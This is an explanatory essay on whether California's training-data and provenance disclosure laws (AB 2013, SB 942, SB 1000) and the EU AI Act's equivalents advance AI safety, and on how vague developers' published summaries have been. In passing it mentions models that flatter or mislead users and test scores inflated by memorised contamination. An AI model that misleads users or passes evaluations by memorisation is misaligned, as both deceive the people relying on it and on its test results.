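# Do Training-Data and Provenance Disclosure Laws Advance AI Safety?

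## What do these laws require, and how could they help AI safety?

Training-data and provenance disclosure laws require developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to tell the public what data they used to build their systems or to mark what those systems produce. The main examples come from California and the European Union. California's AB 2013 and Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act require developers to publish a training-data summary, which describes in general terms what they trained a model on. California's SB 942 and Article 50 of the AI Act require provenance marking, a visible label or hidden signal that identifies content an AI system made or altered. All four took effect between August 2025 and August 2026, and California has already rewritten one of them.

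People disagree about whether these laws advance AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from people who misuse AI systems or from systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. The Transparency Coalition, whose founders had testified for AB 2013, called it a "significant milestone for AI safety and transparency" in *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*. The legislature's aim was more modest. According to the Assembly's floor analysis, which Jones Day (2025) summarises in *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*, the bill was meant to let consumers compare competing systems and judge how far to trust them. A sceptic could argue that lists of data sources mainly help copyright holders, and that the laws matter for safety only as precedents, because if a state may compel a developer to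 publish facts about its data, perhaps it may also compel one to publish how it manages catastrophic risks. But many problems with models start in their training data, and convincing fake recordings are themselves harmful, so public information about either could plausibly help.

### What developers must publish about training data

AB 2013 passed the Assembly 75 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 0. It became law on 28 September 2024 and has applied to developers since 1 January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the full text under *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). The law defines a "developer" as any person, company, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. It sets no minimum size, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further, usually on a narrower set of data)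 counts as a developer if the change materially alters what the model does or how well it does it.

The duty applies retroactively to systems released on or after 1 January 2022, whether free or paid, and applies again with each new release or substantial modification. It covers only systems made publicly available to Californians, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff is exempt, however capable it is.

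The developer must post documentation about its data on its website, including "a high-level summary of the datasets". The statute doesn't define "high-level", but it lists twelve topics that the summary must cover. The developer must name the sources or owners of the datasets, state whether it bought or licensed them, and state whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent. It must also disclose whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must give the number of data points, describe their types, and explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose. Finally, it must report when the data were collected, when it first used them, whether and why it cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model generated.

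Six of the twelve topics begin with "whether", and a one-word answer is enough for most of those. Developers may give the number of data points as a range. None of the topics specifically concerns dangerous material or safety tests. The topic on data cleaning comes closest, because a developer that filtered out harmful text would presumably describe the filter there. The statute defines "train" to include testing and validating a system, so the disclosure duty also covers the data on which a developer tested its model. But the developer need not report whether the test data overlap with the training data, which someone would need to know to judge whether the test was fair.

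The statute exempts three kinds of system: those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and those developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity. The words "sole purpose" keep the first two exemptions narrow, so a general chatbot that can also spot network intrusions would not qualify. There is no exception for trade secrets, so a developer that regards its choice of data as a commercial secret can rely only on the vagueness of "high-level" to protect it. This helps to explain why xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has challenged the law in court.

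The European duty is similar in aim but has a fixed form. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, those that can do a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. Each provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content on a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's body for implementing the Act. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the template, which the Office published on 24 July 2025, as a six-page document in three sections:

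- General information: who the provider is, which model the summary concerns, and broadly what kinds of data went into it.
- Data sources: six subsections, covering public datasets, private datasets, material crawled or scraped from the web, user data, synthetic data, and anything else.
- Data processing: how the provider dealt with limits on text and data mining, and what it did to remove illegal content.

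The entry on illegal content is the only required topic in either law that makes developers address a category of hazardous data, meaning training material that gives a model a dangerous capability or is illegal in itself. It would cover child sexual abuse material, but not legal virology papers that taught a model something useful for making a weapon.

The European summary is not meant to be very exact either. Under Recital 107, which gives the Act's reasons for the duty, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that parties with legitimate interests can exercise and enforce their rights. The notice that accompanies the template balances those interests against providers' need for confidentiality, which AB 2013 does not do. But the shared template lets readers compare companies' summaries, whereas California developers may arrange their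 documentation as they like.

In the EU, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What providers must mark

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), in its analysis of *SB 1000*, describes California's provenance rules as part of a three-step plan: label all AI-generated content as fake, label a large share of genuine content as real, and display the labels prominently online. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, addresses the first step. AB 853, which amended it in 2025, adds duties for the other two.

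SB 942 originally applied to providers whose generative systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes its three requirements. Providers had to offer users the option of a visible label and embed a hidden signal (a "latent disclosure" in the statute) whether or not the user wanted one. They also had to run a free detection tool where anyone could submit a file or web address to check whether that provider's own system had made or altered the content.

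A company that offers only a text generator can meet the definition of a covered provider, but the duties apply only to images, video and audio. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 942* analysis describes an early draft whose detection tool would have covered text too. The enacted law dropped the coverage of text, so California law does not require a mark on a phishing email or fabricated news article written entirely by a chatbot.

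SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the enacted text of AB 853, delayed the start to August. The committee analysis gives the date as 2 August 2026, although the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, has announced it as 1 August. The original version was in force for about eight weeks, until California enacted SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect.

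Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the current law. The Act no longer has a million-user threshold and covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. The entertainment exemption now applies only to video games without user-generated material, and systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 1 January 2029. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label, but images, video and audio must still carry a hidden signal where technically feasible, unless the system made only a minor modification such as a crop or colour change. The signal must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove"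 and work with widely recognised industry standards.

A "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detection tool. The new name is more accurate because the California tool looks for the provider's own signal and reports what it finds, whereas an ordinary detector examines a picture and estimates whether a machine made it. Somebody with a suspicious video would therefore have to guess which company's system produced it, or try one tool after another. SB 1000 eases this a little by letting a provider rely on a suitable third-party tool, which could read the signals of many companies if they all follow a common standard.

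The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), though the statute does not name it. A C2PA credential is a record of a file's origin, cryptographically bound to the file so that tampering with the record can be detected. But as TechInformed points out, someone can strip the record from the file. C2PA's remedy is an invisible watermark in the content or a fingerprint computed from it. A checking tool can use either one to find a copy of the credential stored elsewhere.

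In the committee analysis, Becker argues for dropping the visible label because such labels lead people to treat unlabelled content as authentic and labelled content as suspect, whether or not either inference is warranted. The argument has some force, but an ordinary viewer now sees no provenance information unless she looks for it or a platform shows it to her. Under AB 853, large online platforms must give users a way to inspect this information from 1 January 2027, when duties also begin for sites that host generative models. The plan extends to labelling real content as real on 1 January 2028, when manufacturers of specified capture devices must start building provenance information into what those devices record.

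A mark can also be missing because a company that licenses the model from its provider has switched marking off. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has done this, SB 1000 gives the provider 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. The provider has no duty to look for such cases.

Article 50 of the AI Act is broader in one respect because it covers text. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, and people who use a system to produce a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The European marking and detection rules start on 2 August 2026, according to the three academics who chaired the working group on marking for the EU's code of practice, whose statement appears in the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark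 AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Becker told reporters that California's lawmakers had worked with the EU so that the California and EU measures could start together, according to SFist's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026).

### How disclosure could lead to a safer outcome

Publishing a training-data summary makes a model safer only if someone receives the information, it is specific enough for that person to use, and somebody then acts differently because of it. A peanut warning on a chocolate bar meets all three conditions. An allergic shopper reads it, learns exactly what she needs to know, and can put the bar back. A label that said "contains plants" would also be true, but it would be too vague to help her.

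AB 2013 has only a thin official account of who would use its disclosures and how. Perkins Coie's *New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure of GenAI Training Data* quotes a statement of purpose in which people could compare systems or put "mitigation measures" in place against a particular system's shortcomings. The statement doesn't specify what information people would need to do this. The laws might serve at least four safety goals, which require quite different information.

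**Reliable safety tests.** Developers and governments judge how dangerous a model is largely by testing it. If the training data included the test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, the model may score well only because it memorised the answers. People who run the tests or rely on the results therefore need to know whether the data contained questions from a particular test. A statement that the developer used "publicly available web content" is too vague to settle this. If they knew the questions were in the data, they could throw out the result, write new questions, or hold back a release that relied on the score.

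**Removal of hazardous data.** Disclosure for this purpose would be useful to regulators, child-protection organisations, specialists in biological weapons, and other developers who train on the same collections. They would need to know which collections the developer used and what it filtered out. The developer would be mainly responsible for acting, and could remove the material and retrain, or restrict access to the model. Other developers could avoid the collection.

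Disclosure could help researchers explain a model's behaviour. To trace why a model flatters or misleads its users, a researcher needs some knowledge of the data's sources and their proportions. For synthetic data, the researcher also needs to know which model generated it, since one model's faults can pass to another through such data. The aim is to train the next model on a better mixture of data. Even perfect knowledge of the data would not fully explain a model's behaviour, however, because developers also shape it through the training method. For instance, they can give extra weight to views that are rare in the data, producing a balanced model from an unbalanced dataset.

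**Epistemic security**, the goal of provenance marking, is a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and act on them despite deception and manipulation. The committee analysis describes a fraud in Hong Kong in which a company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video conference where every other participant was fake, including the chief financial officer who ordered the transfers. Marking could have stopped this only if the fraudsters' software had embedded a signal, the conferencing software had read it and shown a warning, and the employee had believed the warning despite seeing what looked like his colleagues. Each step is possible, but SB 942 mainly addresses the embedding, and only when the fraudsters use a system whose provider complies.

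Data disclosure laws could also help AI safety indirectly, almost regardless of what developers disclose. Requiring developers to publish even limited information about their data may accustom them and the courts to compulsory publication. That could make it easier to pass and uphold frontier safety laws, which require developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage severe risks. A data disclosure law could also have the opposite effect if a court strikes it down or if legislators decide that they have already dealt with AI transparency.

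### Levels of disclosure and the three gaps

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Shen, Liu and colleagues at Stanford (2026), gives the most systematic account of how much a developer must disclose to make a given goal achievable. It sorts disclosures by what the developer hands over. At level 1 the developer provides documentation about the data, and at level 2 it provides some form of access to the data themselves.

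| Level | What the developer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Documentation of the datasets | The number of data points |
| 1b | Documentation of how it obtained them | Whether it bought or licensed the data |
| 2a | Answers to membership queries | A novelist asks whether her book was in the training data and gets a yes or no |
| 2b | A sample of the data | Some documents from each phase of training |
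| 2c | The data in full | Every document in at least one component of training, validation or testing |

AB 2013 and the EU template both stay at level 1. Shen and colleagues write that no current policy mandates membership queries. They do not claim that full access would solve every problem, and they accept that access can be costly and can conflict with a developer's business interests. Membership queries are also less simple than they sound, because much text on the internet exists in many copies and near-copies. Whether a document was "in" the data therefore depends on how long and distinctive it is, and on whether a paraphrase counts.

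They argue mainly that disclosure laws fail in three separate ways. One is the *specification gap*, the distance between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. AB 2013 makes a developer state whether its datasets include personal information, and for any large model trained on the web the answer will be yes. That tells a reader that somebody's personal information is included, but she needs a membership query (level 2a) to find out whether hers is. Similarly, a developer's account of how it processed its data (level 1a) might offer some assurance that it removed test questions, but an evaluator again needs a membership query to check for a particular question.

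The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what developers are required to disclose and what anyone checks or compels. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American food labels, the usual model for proposals of "nutrition facts" for AI. When the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 starts from a weaker position because it doesn't assign enforcement to any particular agency. The likely route is California's general unfair competition law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. By contrast, violating Article 50 of the AI Act can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

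The *impact gap* is the distance between the disclosure of information and any change in people's conduct or understanding. It can remain wide even when disclosures are accurate and complete. After the United States made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, companies reported it as an ingredient more often, because declaring it was less risky than leaving it out. The law changed their conduct but didn't help people with the allergy. Shen and colleagues expect similar evasions from AI developers, such as listing thousands of sources without indicating which ones matter. They also doubt that consumers can apply much pressure, because nearly every large model is trained on as much of the internet as its developer can collect, so there may be no cleaner product to switch to. They advise writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret them for everyone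 else.

The three gaps correspond closely to the conditions in the chocolate-bar example. If the information is too vague to use, that is a failure of specification. If it is false or never provided, that is a failure of enforcement. If it is provided, true and precise, but nobody changes what they do, that is a failure of impact.

Shen and colleagues wrote about training data, and weapons-relevant biology and deepfakes were not their main concerns, but their scheme also fits provenance marking fairly well. California's exclusion of text is a specification gap if the aim is to stop scams, since many arrive as text. The enforcement gap is likely to be widest for small providers, which SB 1000 has only just brought under the law, and for licensees that nobody has a duty to monitor. Now that the visible label is gone, the law's impact depends largely on how the large platforms choose to show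 provenance information after 1 January 2027, and on whether anyone looks at it.

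## Whose interests were the laws written to serve?

AB 2013 probably doesn't require disclosures about dangerous material or safety tests because its drafters had other problems in mind. They wrote it mainly for consumers. Copyright holders supported it and could expect to benefit, but the European summary has a clearer copyright purpose. SB 942 is a consumer law too, but it addresses deception, which people who work on AI safety also want to prevent.

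### What legislators wanted from AB 2013

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the bill's author, thought companies were adopting AI much faster than consumers were coming to trust it. *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) quotes her statement that many people had "valid questions" about how developers make these systems and whether the systems are better than what they would replace. She proposed to start with "the foundations", meaning the choice of training data. The uses she suggested for the disclosures, such as comparing rival products, were all things a customer might do.

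The committee agreed that the bill was "oriented towards consumer protection", and this affected its contents. When industry groups asked for an exemption for systems already in use, the committee saw no reason to leave out products that Californians could already buy. It also proposed replacing a description of *each* dataset with a "high-level summary of the datasets", because competitors might combine the separate descriptions to work out exactly what a developer had used. The summary is nearly as useful to a shopper, but much less useful to a researcher who wants to know which dataset a model learned something dangerous from.

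Still, the committee's concerns went beyond consumers' buying decisions. It pointed out that researchers had found suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a common image dataset, and that a developer who wants to remove data from a trained model has to retrain it from scratch. It also warned about "model collapse", in which errors build up as each model trains on the output of the one before. In its example, the tenth model in such a chain responded to a prompt about historical English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits.

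The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) lists more benefits. The committee expected transparency to help people identify bias, address hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and expose privacy and copyright problems. It also quoted a *Harvard Data Science Review* article in which Jack Hardinges and colleagues argued that secrecy about training data hampers researchers trying to remove harmful content from that data. This is probably the closest either committee came to describing safety research as a reason for the bill.

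Hardinges and colleagues also noted that OpenAI had given safety as a reason for *withholding* such information. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI declined to describe how it had constructed the dataset, citing competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models". The safety argument has some merit if the information is detailed enough to show someone how to build a dangerous model, but a high-level summary is far less detailed than that.

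Neither committee mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control in making the case for AB 2013. The Senate committee listed copyright as one of several concerns. The European duty is closer to a copyright law than AB 2013 is, because copyright holders are the only parties Recital 107 names among those whose rights the summary should help enforce.

### Who campaigned for AB 2013, and who opposed it

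In April 2024 the Assembly committee listed five supporters: two privacy and civil liberties groups (Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice), the Transparency Coalition, the Concept Art Association and the Santa Monica Democratic Club. By June, the Senate committee's list also included the California Labor Federation and the state Democratic Party. Only the Concept Art Association represented people whose work developers might have copied.

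The larger rights holders' groups appear later, in a joint letter urging the governor to sign the bill. The Transparency Coalition (2024) released the letter on 24 September, after the legislature had passed the bill. The other signatories included the American screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the National Music Publishers Association and the Dataset Providers Alliance. The Alliance's members sell licensed data and would presumably gain if developers had to disclose their use of unlicensed data. These groups may have worked for the bill earlier without registering their support, but the committees' lists don't suggest that they led the campaign.

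The bill's supporters also wanted different things from it. The Concept Art Association called it "an imperative first stone on the path to protection" and described the way developers acquired data as predatory. Oakland Privacy wanted to root out illegally or unethically sourced datasets, citing Clearview AI, which scraped almost 20 billion images from social media. The Labor Federation was concerned about workers whose employers use AI to hire or evaluate them.

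The Transparency Coalition, which had called the bill a milestone for AI safety, took a broad view of safety. In an account of its co-founder's testimony, it described training data as a primary factor in the "health, safety, and reliability" of what a model produces. It had also reposted a *Scientific American* opinion piece under the heading *Focus on AI's real harms, not end-of-humanity hype*. The piece argued that the real threats from AI were problems such as discrimination in housing and health care, hate speech and wage theft, rather than human extinction. Reposting an article doesn't make it the Coalition's policy, but it would be a mistake to read "AI safety" in its announcement as a reference to catastrophic risk.

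SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors later co-sponsored a separate bill, AB 412, which is fairly good evidence that AB 2013 wasn't the copyright law rights holders wanted. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described AB 412, developers would have to document the registered copyrighted works in their training data, and either publish the list or let owners ask which of their works were on it. The version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) would require a process through which a copyright holder could find out whether a developer had used her material, which is close to a membership query. A novelist needs that kind of answer to enforce her rights, and AB 2013 doesn't give her one. The specification gap is therefore a problem for copyright holders as well as for safety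 researchers.

Most of AB 2013's opponents were business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet (which represents technology companies) and several groups of insurers. They wanted to protect trade secrets and to limit the bill to high-risk systems. The Chamber of Commerce also doubted that the disclosures would help people predict how well a model would perform, since a model trained on suitable data may still do badly at a particular task. The same reasoning applies to safety. Someone who knows that a model was trained on chemistry papers still has to test it to find out whether it will help make a nerve agent.

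Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, asked whether the disclosures were meant for engineers and scientists or for the public. Disclosures for experts could be highly technical, but for the public the law would need to prescribe a readable format, or the documents might be "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer". The legislature never really settled the question. The final law requires a summary too general for most engineers' purposes and prescribes no format for the public.

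### SB 942 and deception

SB 942 had little to do with copyright. As Senator Becker introduced it, *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) stated an intent to let consumers "easily determine" whether generative AI had made an image, recording or piece of text. The California Legislature formally described the final version as "relating to consumer protection". Such formal descriptions aren't a very reliable guide to purpose, however, since *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) is described as an act "relating to artificial intelligence", even though its author talked mostly about consumers.

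The harms that legislators had in mind are a better guide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) focuses on pornographic deepfakes, scams and election disinformation. In one of its examples, a fake recording spread online days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a leading candidate appeared to boast that he had rigged the vote. He lost, though nobody can say whether the recording was the reason. In another, between 5,000 and 20,000 people in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the state's primary.

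The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) adds another harm, the "liar's dividend". Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on tape can claim the real recording is fake. This harm can occur even if nobody believes a deepfake, and it is much closer to epistemic security than to ordinary consumer protection. The committee also quoted the EU AI Act's reasons for requiring marks, which include "manipulation at scale" and damage to trust in the information ecosystem as well as fraud and consumer deception.

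SB 942's supporters reflected these aims. *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, named Oakland Privacy, the Transparency Coalition, a children's rights group and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, whose director hoped the law would help to "safeguard democracy in the age of AI". The main opponents objected more to the bill's methods than to its purpose. TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker) Oppose as Amended* (2024) endorsed the aim of greater trust in online content but objected to the technical requirements. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill that revised the law in 2026, TechNet had moved to "support if amended", and nobody registered opposition.

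So the sceptic is right that SB 942 is a consumer law, but this is a weaker objection to SB 942 than to AB 2013. A law that protected consumers from deepfakes would also directly advance one of the four safety goals.

### Why safety organisations are defending AB 2013

The best evidence that AB 2013 matters to people who work on AI safety comes from xAI's lawsuit against it. In July 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit known as LASST, filed a brief asking the appeals court to uphold the law. Eighteen other organisations joined the brief, including Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Secure AI Project, which works to reduce "risks of severe harm from advanced AI". A strategist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, signed in a personal capacity. Several child-protection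 groups also joined, but the National Association of Voice Actors was the only performers' organisation. This coalition is very different from the one that wrote to the governor in 2024.

The brief is mostly about consumers. LASST argued that parents care whether the chatbot on a child's phone was trained on data containing child pornography, and that financial advisers can't meet their duties to clients if they know nothing about the data used to build their tools. It also described three other state interests that the disclosures could serve.

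The first was public health. LASST wanted people to be able to find out whether a developer had used datasets correlated with "AI psychosis" or suicidal thoughts, or datasets curated to prevent them. But AB 2013 doesn't specifically require developers to disclose either. If a developer chooses to write enough detail, it might mention such curation when describing how it cleaned its data, and a reader might recognise a troubling source by name.

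On child safety, LASST cited the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse, a 26,362% increase from 2024, which implies about 13 videos that year. The figures show that the harm is growing quickly, but they don't measure how much of it results from abuse images in training data. LASST argued that disclosure would help the public find out whether developers had used datasets known to contain such images, and credited the Assembly committee with the same point. But the committee had cited the images as an example of developers' haste and hadn't explained how a summary would help. LASST's argument is reasonable where a developer names its datasets and somebody else has already inspected them.

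LASST's privacy argument fits the law's text best, because AB 2013 specifically requires developers to disclose whether their training data include personal information. LASST pointed out that users can sometimes get a model to repeat an email address or phone number from that data.

Catastrophic risk is missing from these interests. Legal tactics can explain at most part of this omission. A court has to decide whether the disclosures serve a substantial government interest, so a lawyer will choose interests that judges already recognise or that the legislature discussed. But LASST's argument about AI psychosis doesn't rest on anything the legislature had discussed. If a training-data summary could help prevent a catastrophe just as directly, a safety organisation would have had good reason to explain how.

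LASST also had a reason to defend the law regardless of what the summaries contain. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), written for LASST the day after it filed the brief, Whitmer and Rashkovich warned that a victory for xAI would become "a roadmap" for challenging other transparency laws. They named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, all frontier safety laws. This supports the view that AB 2013 matters to safety mainly as a precedent, but doesn't prove it, since Whitmer and Rashkovich may also think the summaries are useful in themselves.

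### Has anyone used the disclosures?

A defender of AB 2013 can reply that a law may have effects its sponsor did not intend. Naval officers kept logbooks to help them navigate, and climate scientists now use those logbooks to reconstruct the weather of past centuries. Training-data summaries might similarly help safety researchers, even if Irwin never had them in mind. But the logbooks were useful to climate scientists only because officers had recorded the wind and weather in detail every day, and the summaries would help safety researchers only if they contained the information those researchers need.

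The test of this reply is who uses the summaries and what they do differently as a result. If an evaluator threw out a test score after reading a summary, or a child-protection group used one to trace a contaminated dataset to a particular model, that would be evidence of a safety benefit. A buyer who rejected a product because of its summary would show that the law was working as Irwin intended. If the main users were lawyers suing over copied books, the sceptic would have a strong case.

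So far, the law's defenders have mostly argued from what people *could* do with its disclosures. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation, filed a brief supporting AB 2013. According to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*, the Center believes that such laws help reporters do their job, but the article gives no example of a story that drew on a summary. The Center is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its journalism without permission, so it could use the disclosures in litigation too. LASST's evidence that buyers care about training data consists largely of professional guidance and commentary on what buyers should consider, and it doesn't describe a buyer who consulted an AB 2013 summary.

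Whitmer and Rashkovich cite a real case of outsiders finding something dangerous, abuse images in the dataset behind an early image generator. But they explain that the public learned of the images because researchers "were able to look inside that dataset", and AB 2013 doesn't require access to the data themselves. The case therefore supports a stronger law more than it supports AB 2013.

Blankvoort and colleagues have read the European summaries and assessed their quality. This work is useful, but assessing a disclosure is different from using it to make a model safer.

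Even so, some people may be using the California summaries. Developers have had to publish them only since January 2026, and an evaluator or a company's purchasing department may consult one without telling anybody. But xAI argued in court that consumers don't care about training data, and a single example of a customer, reporter or safety researcher acting on a summary would have been a good answer.

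## What have developers disclosed so far, and can anyone check it?

Nobody has produced such an example, perhaps partly because the summaries contain so little to act on. The largest developers have published documents under both laws, but they mostly describe their data in categories that would also fit any rival's data. Outsiders also have few ways to check the descriptions.

### The California documents

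OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs and covers every generative system the company offers to the public in California. OpenAI lists its sources as publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size of its datasets as "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word) and says it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. OpenAI describes its data cleaning only by saying that it takes steps to reduce personal information and uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. A reader can't tell what the techniques are or whether any of them removes dangerous material.

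Google's statement is similarly brief, according to Shen and colleagues, although it covers products ranging from advertising and Pixel phones to YouTube and Gemini. Google is slightly more direct than OpenAI about personal data. It says some of its datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information or both, whereas OpenAI says its data *may* include them. But because Google gives one answer for so many products, readers learn very little about any of them.

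xAI has published a document too, even while suing to block the law. Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, found it about as vague as OpenAI's. He and Shen and colleagues agree that Anthropic's is the most detailed of the documents they compared.

Anthropic's disclosure doesn't name any datasets. Two weeks after AB 2013 began to apply, the law firm Goodwin noted in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic had described only general categories of data. California had issued no guidance on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, and Goodwin thought other developers had been waiting to see what the leading companies would do. If so, the first documents may have set a low standard for them. When Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weights model in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found "almost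 nothing of interest" in its training data documentation. That is only one case, and the company may have had its own reasons for saying so little.

### What a safety researcher would learn from Anthropic

Anthropic's document is the most detailed, so it is the most likely to show that the law is useful. Johnston quotes Anthropic's answers on several of the topics listed in the law.

**Sources.** Anthropic says it uses public web pages, data from third parties and labelling services, contributions from users who have opted in, and data it generates itself. Johnston's paraphrase, "we train on the internet, and data people sell us", is harsh but roughly accurate. If a researcher found that a Claude model knew more than it should about growing a dangerous virus, she would want to know whether that knowledge came from journals on the open web or from a specialist dataset Anthropic bought, because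 the remedy would be different. Anthropic's disclosure mentions both kinds of source, but she couldn't use it to tell which one was responsible.

Anthropic gives the number of data points as "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Johnston thinks this is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, and points out that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. "Billions" isn't strictly false, since a trillion is a thousand billion, but it would greatly understate a total in the trillions. Even an exact total would be of limited use to a safety researcher, who mainly needs to know how much of the data concerned a particular subject.

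Anthropic's disclosure refers readers to each model's system card, the report on tests and risks that accompanies a release, for the period in which it collected public data. Johnston looked in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and couldn't find the period. He also couldn't find the dates on which Anthropic first used its datasets in either the disclosure or the card. The missing collection period matters because a model can't have memorised a test written after its last training data was collected, so a precise date would let an evaluator rule out contamination for newer tests.

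**Cleaning.** Goodwin reports that Anthropic uses tools to obscure sensitive data and adjusts its models after the main phase of training so that they reveal less personal information. These measures protect privacy. Johnston complains that Anthropic doesn't explain how it filters its data more generally. Anthropic's document lists "safety and adversarial data" as one of four types of training data, alongside text, images and human preferences. The label presumably refers to examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests or resist manipulation. A safety researcher would want to know which harms the examples cover and how many examples there are, but can't learn either from the label alone.

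Anthropic says its data may include aggregate consumer information, "to the extent such information is present" in web content or acquired datasets. Johnston observes that anyone could have written this without looking at the data. He suspects that an AI system wrote the document, because the AI-text detector Pangram classified all of it as machine-generated. The detector could be wrong, and a machine-written disclosure could still be accurate. In a more revealing test, he asked Claude to write a vague disclosure for an imaginary AI company, and some of the results had phrases almost identical to Anthropic's. If a chatbot can write much the same disclosure about a company that doesn't exist, the real one can't contain much information about Anthropic.

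### What the European template has added

The EU's fixed template should make vague answers easier to spot. Blankvoort and colleagues, two researchers in Dublin and one at Mozilla, turned it into 242 checks. They scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, gave more weight to the important ones, and averaged the results into one percentage for transparency and another for usefulness. Transparency means the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness means people can find and understand it well enough to act on it, chiefly to enforce their rights.

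An exhaustive search in January 2026 found four public summaries. The assessment also covered a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it a public summary.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% | 97.14% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.02% | 71.11% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% | 94.74% |
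| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50% | 86.01% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% | 24.54% |

Microsoft's low score is easy to understand, since it answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The high scores are harder to interpret. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the documents without inspecting the datasets, so a provider that filled in the form clearly but falsely could still have scored well. Bria also had an easier task than the others because it reported using only licensed data, about which the template requires relatively little.

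Researchers found no disclosures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although the duty to disclose had applied to new models for five months. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. The AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone.

The summaries began to appear as the enforcement date of 2 August approached. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July. The first versions of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July, respectively. By 7 August the Dublin researchers at the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries, according to their *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Their running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*,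 now has 80, including some from all six of the large providers. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines prompted providers to publish when the legal duty alone had not.

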